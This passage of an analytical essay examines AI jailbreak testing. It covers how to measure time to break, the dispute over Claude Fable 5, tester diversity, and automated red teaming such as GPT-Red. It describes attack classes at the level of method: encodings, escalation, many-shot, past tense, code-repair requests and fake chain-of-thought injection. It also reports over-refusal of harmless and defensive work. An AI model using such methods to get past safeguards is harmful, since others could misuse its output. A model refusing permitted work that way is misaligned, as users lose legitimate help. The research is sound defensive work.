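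The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 supports that claim. The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose, so SpaceXAI could evidently improve its protection in one subject. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said companies had generally started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it and the line between safe and dangerous questions was clearer there.

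This comparison counts against the strongest version of the explanation that new releases were broken quickly because the underlying cause had not been repaired. By July 2026, some companies had a working repair for fixed attacks built from public techniques. The comparison doesn't cover attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and it doesn't apply to 2023, when the layered defences of the stronger models did not yet exist.

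Timm and colleagues also found that the expert and the random search tended to succeed on the same pairs of subject and weaker model. Across the ten pairs, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. However, the expert had to build every attack from the same 67 techniques and so had no opportunity to find a new class.

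Combining known techniques makes it harder to say whether a jailbreak is new. Gleave said that almost none of the techniques work alone and that they succeed when combined. A developer could train a model to resist role-play and encodings separately and still miss a prompt that uses both. This seems to be more a failure to test enough combinations than a failure to imagine new attacks, because a program can generate the combinations without any new idea.

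Old prompts can also stop working even when the class of jailbreak they belong to hasn't been fixed. 0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, tests every new model against its whole catalogue. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the last test ended early when Anthropic suspended access. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is or how many of its prompts Anthropic could have blocked one by one. Whether Opus 4.8 counts as broken depends on the definition, because 91 old jailbreaks worked on it in 0DIN's test but none of FAR.AI's attacks was universal.

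### Failures that nobody announces

A firm that attacks a new model for a week and gets nowhere has little reason to issue a press release. Suppose that twenty firms try to break a model on launch day, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding within the first hour. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

The public would then probably read that the model was broken within an hour, and would not hear about the eighteen or so firms that failed, even if the successful firm reported its own result honestly. Firms that sell testing gain most from fast, alarming results, which makes the reporting more selective.

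Public records can also make models look safer than they are, because someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may report it privately, sell it or keep it for later use. The Cognitive Revolution's list of topics for Gleave's interview includes the idea that jailbreaks are becoming assets like zero-days, software flaws that attackers guard closely because the maker doesn't yet know about them. If this continues, the best-protected models will have the least complete public record. UK AISI's researchers do much of their testing before release. According to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, they had broken every frontier model they tested, though with increasing effort.

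Popularity distorts the dates too. Thousands of people attack a new ChatGPT model on its first day, while a little-known model may go untouched for months. If each attacker has a constant chance of success per hour and would need $T$ hours on average, $N$ attackers working independently will produce the first break after an average of

$$\frac{T}{N}\text{ hours}.$$

With $T=1{,}000$ hours and $N=10{,}000$ attackers, that is six minutes. A model that would take a typical attacker half a year of full-time work to break could therefore be broken almost immediately.

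### Measuring time to break fairly

A fair measure would count hours of work instead of days since release, and would include the testers who failed. In an invented trial, ten testers each have up to 40 hours to break a model. Four succeed, after 5, 10, 20 and 25 hours, and six give up at the limit. The successes alone suggest an average of 15 hours. But the ten testers worked for 300 hours altogether and produced four breaks, so if the chance of success per hour is constant, the better estimate is

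$$\frac{60+240}{4}=75\text{ hours per break}.$$

Leaving out the failed attempts made the model look five times easier to break. Counting them also works for a model that nobody breaks. If 400 hours of attempts all fail, the average time needed to break it is probably well above 100 hours.

The trial would also have to define which date counts as the release. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of 26 June that GPT-5.6 would begin as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and OpenAI dated the system card 9 July. Depending on the date chosen, a jailbreak found on 8 July would come twelve days after release or one day before it.

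Testers also need equivalent access. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A well-known jailbreaker with a flagged account may therefore face a stricter model than an ordinary customer does, and might need a week to find a break that someone with a new account could find in a day.

Organisers would have to fix the harmful requests, the judge and the success threshold in advance, and use them for every model. They could then run two tests. One would apply attacks from known classes on the first day, as FAR.AI did, to look for known weaknesses that had not been fixed. The other would give people a set number of hours to try any attack, and specialists would then sort the successful attacks into known and new classes. Only the second test could find a new class, and it would need full logs because a tester who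 succeeds with a known attack may have abandoned a promising new one earlier.

Gleave's estimates are the closest thing to such a measure across different kinds of model. He said that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading model whose weights are public. He is one experienced tester speaking in an interview, and he did not give the number of people, attempts or failures behind these estimates.

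## Claude Fable 5 and what counts as a break

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday evening, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator and a team of Amazon researchers had each reported getting past its safeguards, and the US government had imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic denied that either report showed a serious failure. The two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as a break, and Anthropic later proposed a scale for judging such cases.

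### What Anthropic tested before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports in the system card that the unprotected model scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

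In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The red-teaming organisations it hired had not found one on long tasks either, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner sent harmful cyber requests one message at a time, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier models had, but most of the tasks were simple.

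Three days later, Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours, shared among the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff. Its main reported result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That result doesn't show how many narrow ones the testers found, and UK AISI's progress suggests that testers might have found a universal one with more time.

### Pliny's claim

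Pliny announced his break within two days of the launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he used several AI agents together, and he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that he claimed to have used look-alike characters and fictional stories, both familiar ways to disguise a request.

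Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. It said Pliny had gotten the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed them.

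Some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8, since a user can still get a reply from this fallback model after the classifier has worked as intended. But no independent expert seems to have published a comparison of the screenshots with Anthropic's records. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

The two sides defined "jailbreak" differently. Under the usual definition, getting a model past its refusal training is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that also defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. According to Davies, of UK AISI, this kind of disagreement arises because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. A model can therefore look robust in its system card, yet shocking outputs can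 still appear on social media soon after release.

### The Amazon report

The Amazon researchers used a different method. Amazon does not appear to have published their report. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report when Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has seen it.

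According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked it to. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check the result. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, gives the opposing argument that an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software, since a model has to find a flaw before repairing it.

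On 12 June, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test repairs. The exploit code may have been one of these scripts, since one way to test a repair is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works.

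Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It says Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. If this is right, these particular results gave an attacker almost nothing new.

But the researchers had used flaws that were already on record or that they had planted themselves. The special danger of the underlying model is that it may find flaws other models miss. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether asking it to repair harder code would have brought out that ability.

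### The suspension

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury Secretary, and that the Commerce Secretary then issued the order. Amazon has said little in public. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that governments often ask Amazon about security risks and that it does not share the details. It also cites a *Politico* report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have raised the matter unprompted.

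The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. It said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The government's side of the story comes mostly from unnamed officials, and it conflicts with Anthropic's:

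- Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company suddenly got 90 minutes' notice and had heard of no security threat beforehand.
- David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and Anthropic had done nothing, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*.
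- *Semafor* reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of having already used the method. It was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it.

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much an adversary would gain. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that other models could already do similar work, although Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision at all. Because the government has made so little of its reasoning public, the order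 is weak evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence relies on blocking many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

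A margin helps against jailbreaks, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful and blocks anything above 50%. An attacker disguises a request that would normally score 90%, and the score falls to 30%, so the request gets through. If the developer lowers the limit to 5%, the same disguise fails. A slight disguise may still get a request past the classifier, but only a nearly harmless one, such as a request whose score falls from 8% to 4%.

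Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in this minor category. These jailbreaks got the model to do something the classifiers usually block, but not what the classifiers mainly exist to prevent.

That judgment depends on what counts as dangerous. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the classifiers to block. It rates repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. Most of what Amazon obtained fits these descriptions. But Anthropic rates exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The one exploit in the Amazon report therefore looks like a failure of the safeguard by Anthropic's own standard, even if Haiku could have written the same code. Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it can't show what the company would have counted as dangerous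 beforehand.

The margin means that the safeguards also interrupt harmless sessions. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose that out of a million sessions, 100 are real attacks and the safeguards trigger in 40,000. Even if the classifiers catch all 100 attacks, more than 99.7% of the sessions they interrupt are harmless. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

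To end the suspension, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, because Fable 5 was passing routine defensive work to a weaker model.

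The 99% figure covers one known method, and a patient attacker might still succeed by trying it many times. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

### Where only Anthropic's word exists

| Anthropic's claim | Support from others |
|---|---|
| Some of Pliny's answers did not come from Fable 5 | None published |
| Weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report | Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter agree that other models can do similar work, but nobody has published a replication |
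| The new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases | None published |
| CAISI agrees that the old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | None published by CAISI |
| The new classifier flags more harmless requests | Moussouris makes the same complaint |

Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post says only that CAISI tested both sets of safeguards and thought highly of them.

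Independent tests partly support the broader claim that Fable 5 is hard to break. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers the same research that tested fixed disguises such as Base64, found that both models resisted most automated attacks. The successes came mainly from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI's July comparison also found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

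### The draft severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been so confused partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

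An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that would significantly speed up an expert and could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on a single flaw scores zero.
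- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the method. One that is already public gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the assessor stops there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise, for example if a fix is unlikely soon. One example from the top of the scale is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

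Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been large. A method that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, and the remaining points would depend on how easy the method was to use and to learn. Even if the total were low, Anthropic could raise the level, because its listed reasons for doing so include discovering a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

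Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model does exactly the same thing. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the method were public and took no effort.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon findings would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could produce them. This rating treats the set of flaws in the report as the jailbreak, so the gain over weaker models is zero. If the assessor counted the method as the jailbreak instead, they would need to know the most serious flaw the method could uncover.

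### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber objects to companies owning a scale that rates their own models, much as people would distrust a software maker that scored its own security flaws. The rule against lowering a score offers only limited protection, because the developer may also measure the capability gain, and a zero there ends the assessment before the minimum applies.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can also understate what attackers gain. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month, and jailbreakers get each one to find flaws that no earlier tool could. If each company counts the other two models as existing tools, all three jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained a great deal. Anthropic would need to specify whether a model that helps only when jailbroken counts as an existing tool.

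0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead treats a jailbreak as more severe when it works on more companies' models. Neither approach is clearly wrong, since Anthropic is assessing what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options and 0DIN is assessing how much of the industry is vulnerable.

Security specialists have also had mixed experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws and the model for Anthropic's proposal. Resilient Cyber notes that the US government recently stopped using it to set repair deadlines, because a CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, and Anthropic's four criteria don't cover that difference.

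Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests building on a scoring system from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The writer discloses being a founding member of the scoring project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

By early October 2026, no final version of the scale had appeared, and no other company had formally adopted it. But Anthropic has changed what it blocks. Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, that the model will let users look for flaws in source code. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would presumably no longer count as a jailbreak, although the exploit still might.

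### Whether the red team missed it

The red team missed something, at least in a narrow sense. Fable 5 refused to review code but then agreed to repair it, and Anthropic considered this serious enough to train a new classifier. Pliny's claim is harder to count as a miss, because Anthropic had never said the model's own refusals would hold without the classifiers.

Amazon's method was simple, which fits the imagination explanation. Like the past-tense attack, it changed the wording of the request and needed no technical trick. But testers may well have noticed that the model would repair code and considered this acceptable, since Anthropic wanted to allow such work. Determining which explanation is right would require the testers' logs.

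There is little sign that testers needed more time. Amazon raised its concerns with officials two days after the launch, according to *Politico*, and thousands of programmers ask models to repair code every day. Amazon's researchers may also have had a head start, because the company was a Glasswing partner and the report also covers Mythos. The scale explanation would better fit UK AISI's unfinished universal jailbreak, which the institute might have completed with more time.

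There is a stronger case that the underlying cause was not repaired, although it differs from the cause of the cipher attacks, which was gaps in refusal training. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a classifier often can't determine from a request who is asking or why. Anthropic could not block Amazon's method without also blocking more legitimate work, and a few months later it chose to allow searches for flaws in source code.

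Supporters of the cost explanation would not call this a significant miss. Anthropic had warned at launch that jailbreaks would probably appear. The Amazon method was also narrow and, as far as anyone has shown, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. This is the most convincing reading of the public evidence, but it relies heavily on Anthropic's tests of its own product. Independent researchers could check it by trying Amazon's method, with the original safeguards in place, on code containing flaws that weaker models can't find. If Fable 5 found those flaws, the red team would have missed something much more serious.

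## Whether more or different testers would have found them

Suppose one in 100,000 attempts uses a certain new class of jailbreak. A red team that makes 5,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding the class, and a team that makes a million attempts will almost certainly find it. The scale explanation relies on this kind of calculation, which doesn't hold if nobody on the team would ever write that kind of input.

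### Attempts are not interchangeable

A rate of one in 100,000 is an average over many people, and it can hide large differences between them. If one person in 200 would ever think of the class, and such a person tries it once in every 500 attempts, the average is still one in 100,000. If ten testers split 500,000 attempts evenly, they have only about a 5% chance of finding the class, because that is about the chance that any of them would think of it. If a thousand testers split the same number of attempts evenly, they have a 96% chance.

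If a share $q$ of people would think of the class, and they try it at a rate $r$, then $m$ testers with $t$ attempts each find it with a probability of

$$1-\left[1-q\left(1-(1-r)^{t}\right)\right]^{m}.$$

As $t$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1-(1-q)^m$, which depends only on how many people take part and how common the idea is. If $q$ is one in 200, the ceiling is 22% for 50 people (roughly the number of experts OpenAI recruited for GPT-4) and 87% for 400 (roughly the number of outside testers for GPT-5).

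The real ceilings may be lower, because the formula assumes that each tester's ideas are independent of the others'.

### Where testers get their ideas

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

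Few of them had a systematic method. They picked up tricks from Twitter, Reddit and Discord, varied them, and relied on intuition about what would work. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One professional red teamer said the team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and built a new set of tools by doing what Twitter users were doing.

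Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some of these match classes that researchers published later.

| Class | In the interviews | First study of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | One participant mentioned using Base64 and ROT13 to get round restrictions | July 2023 |
| Gradual escalation | One participant began with a basic question and asked for slightly more each time | April 2024 |
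| Many-shot jailbreaking | One participant gave the model some examples to continue, but apparently not hundreds | April 2024 |
| Past tense | Not among the techniques | July 2024 |
| Optimised suffixes | Not among the techniques, but the study covered only attacks written by hand | July 2023 |

The first row strengthens the case that people had anticipated encoding attacks, because somebody was using Base64 against language models before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Inie and colleagues published their study that November, after Wei and colleagues' paper, so this is evidence of earlier use but not of earlier publication. Inie and colleagues give no success rate for the technique.

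The participant who escalated gradually wanted the model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, the scenario in a well-known thought experiment about AI. They would first ask how to make more paper clips, then how to make a thousand tons, then a million. Russinovich and colleagues published a similar method of small steps more than a year later.

A group of only 28 people therefore knew two of the five classes and a weak form of a third. If OpenAI had hired several of them and asked for their best tricks, it might have found those classes without a million attempts. This is evidence for using different testers rather than more testers. However, the 28 were among the most active members of a much larger crowd, and their tricks had already passed between many people. The crowd may have needed a huge number of attempts to produce those tricks.

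Both explanations fit the past-tense jailbreak less well. The closest example in the paper by Inie and colleagues is a prompt that asks the model to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her time at a napalm factory. The prompt asks about the past, but they classify it as a distraction, and nobody seems to have tried the past tense without the story.

By the 28th interview, the researchers were hearing little that changed their categories, so more interviews with similar people would probably not have revealed the past-tense jailbreak. But since participants recommended one another, they were likely to know the same tricks, and people outside that circle might have had other ideas. One participant expected attackers to give up English for instructions that confuse models in unforeseeable ways, but had no method for finding such instructions. This fairly describes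 the suffixes that Zou and colleagues published about six months later.

Inie and colleagues also cite a user study with 92 participants from different backgrounds. People without technical training could jailbreak models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

### Public contests

A public contest increases both the number of testers and the number of attempts. If someone finds a new class of jailbreak in a contest, it is hard to tell which increase led to the discovery.

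Contest rules matter too. HackAPrompt, a global contest that produced a large public collection of attacks, had ten levels of difficulty, and the goal was almost always to make the model print one fixed phrase. This makes scoring easy, but Inie and colleagues ask whether it influenced entrants' strategies. A model would not normally refuse to print a harmless phrase, so such a contest may not reward a trick that only gets past refusals.

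UK AISI ran a public competition with the security firm Gray Swan AI. Attacks from the competition succeeded about as often on more capable models as on less capable ones, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's greater capability to protect it against jailbreaks that nobody has looked for.

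The total number of entrants or attempts would not settle whether a contest had run out of ideas. A better guide is how many classes turned up exactly once. In a standard method called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen class is roughly

$$\frac{\text{classes found exactly once}}{\text{all successful attempts}}.$$

If a contest produced 1,000 successes and 20 classes appeared only once, about one in fifty further successes would belong to a new class, so more attempts would be worthwhile. If every class had appeared dozens of times, the same crowd would probably find little more, however long it continued. These estimates apply only to people like those who entered, so a different crowd could still find something new immediately.

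### Expert hours

UK AISI timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The first system took ten minutes because an attack that was already public worked. The second took over seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a jailbreak that AISI calls novel. AISI doesn't describe this jailbreak, so it could be a new class or a new instance of an old one.

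Davies calls these times "a pretty rough metric", and they vary widely. One recent model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. He also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. If so, the forty-fold increase may understate how much the defences improved, although that figure comes from only two systems.

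UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them, including tasks that take an AI agent many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The institute often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards too. But according to OpenAI, it knew the exact wording of the company's policy and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. Ordinary attackers lack these advantages and would probably have needed longer.

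These results suggest that more testing hours alone would not be enough. OpenAI's outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5, while a few specialists broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. The comparison is loose because many of the GPT-5 testers were examining other risks, but it suggests that the right person can achieve as much in an hour as others do in hundreds. Outsiders spent 1,000 hours on the Fable 5 bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which could reflect stronger safeguards, less informed testers or both.

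OpenAI's private testing firms have worked on many of its launches. The company considers this an advantage because the firms already know its policies and don't have to start over with each model. But a returning team is likely to bring many of the same ideas, so it makes sense to add some newcomers each time.

### Automated search

Programs can make far more attempts than people. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best universal jailbreak it found hardly affected the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the cyber exercises with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

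UK AISI nevertheless kept finding universal jailbreaks in the same model. OpenAI doesn't report whether its programs had found any of them. If they had found none, that would be good evidence that people and programs try different kinds of attacks.

Automated attacks have long tended to lack variety. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced attacks that were new but ineffective. This happens partly because a program trained only to succeed can do well by repeating one trick that works, and rewarding only novelty lets it do well with useless text.

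*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method meant to produce attacks that are both varied and successful. In one part of the method, a version of GPT-4 suggests many goals for an attacker, such as learning how to steal a car. These goals vary the subject matter, but finding a new class of jailbreak requires variety in how the attacker asks, which is harder to specify in advance.

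### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since trained programs to attack its agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. The most ambitious of these programs is GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's training as the largest documented training run for language model safety. Wallace also led the 2019 work on universal strings.

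GPT-Red trains against a varied group of models learning to defend themselves. In each round, it receives a goal, such as making an agent delete a directory, and may change one thing the agent will read, such as a search result. It tests drafts on the defending model and revises them based on the results before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task.

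A trick stops earning rewards as the defenders learn to resist it, so GPT-Red has to find another. Training against several defenders also makes GPT-Red less likely to learn only the quirks of one model.

In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that another attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. The formulas above treat every attempt as independent, so they underestimate how often testers who learn as they go will succeed.

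The main result in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The paper reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that differed from those in its training, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, without this training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote just one attack per scenario, and did better when it could query the defender. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes from being able to test and revise its attacks. Its success in more scenarios also doesn't mean that it used more kinds of attack.

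OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Sol then failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But that rate measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that models can learn to resist the attack patterns in their training data but stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Whether a program has found a new class

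The best candidate is an attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The attacker writes text that looks like the target model's reasoning, and the model acts on it as if the reasoning were its own. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found this "novel class" of prompt injection. The attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

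OpenAI relied on its own judgment in calling the class new, and similar ideas existed before. Many-shot jailbreaking also works by presenting the attacker's text as an assistant's earlier words. One of Inie and colleagues' participants described using special markers to make a model treat the user's message as finished and the text after it as a new instruction. In all three cases, the model misidentifies where text came from. Fake reasoning could be a new class or a new instance of an existing one, depending on how broadly one defines that shared cause.

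Optimised suffixes are a different case. Zou and colleagues thought of this class of jailbreak and designed the search, and their program then found the individual strings.

There is one plausible example of a program finding a new class of prompt injection, and no clear public example for jailbreaks in the strict sense. This scarcity is weaker evidence against automated search than it may seem, because developers don't publish most of what their programs find. OpenAI plans to keep using people and outside organisations alongside GPT-Red. This makes sense because people attacking over several messages have beaten defences that automated single-message attacks rarely got past.

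### How a missed class becomes a routine test

After somebody publishes a jailbreak class, testers no longer have to think of it themselves. When Crescendo came out in 2024, Russinovich and colleagues complained that the standard tests used only single messages. Two years later, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with attackers that adapt to the model's replies and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, using attack strategies from its internal red-teaming exercises.

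GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so knowing the class and testing for it had evidently not been enough to produce a clear improvement. This fits the unrepaired-cause explanation better than the other two explanations. The result is tentative because OpenAI was still changing the test and described the scores as directional. The scores also become less reliable when attackers have many attempts.

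### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the two explanations by separately varying the testers and the hours they spend. They would need an unpublished weakness, so that testers couldn't look it up. They could create one by training an open model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as cheese, except when asked in one unusual way. Leaving that weakness unfixed would put nobody at risk.

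Some teams would have ten security specialists, and others ten people from different professions and countries. Half the teams of each kind would have 100 hours in total, and the other half 1,000. If the scale explanation is right, the extra hours should help both kinds of team a lot. If the imagination explanation is right, the mixed teams should do better than the specialists in the same number of hours, and extra time should help the specialists little.

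The researchers could then give the specialists who failed a short hint, such as to try changing the grammar of the question. If the specialists then succeeded within minutes, that would suggest they had lacked the idea. If they still needed many hours, the difficulty was probably the search. An automated attacker with the same access could go through the same stages.

The experiment would need many teams, because each team's result shows only whether it found the gap. If specialists found it 20% of the time and mixed teams 40%, the researchers would need about 80 teams of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer teams by leaving several gaps in each model, but a team that found one might then find the others more easily.

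The researchers would also have to invent the gaps, so the test would be limited to inputs somebody has already imagined. Choosing the gaps at random from a long list of languages, formats and grammatical changes would at least stop the researchers from picking ones they expected a particular kind of team to find.

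## Whether defences can stop classes nobody has thought of

If a defence could stop unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, testers would have less need to think of them first. Refusal training has a poor record of doing this, since every class in this history worked on models that had been through it. Safety classifiers are more promising, because one that checks the model's answer may not need to recognise the trick in the request.

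### Classifiers trained on written rules

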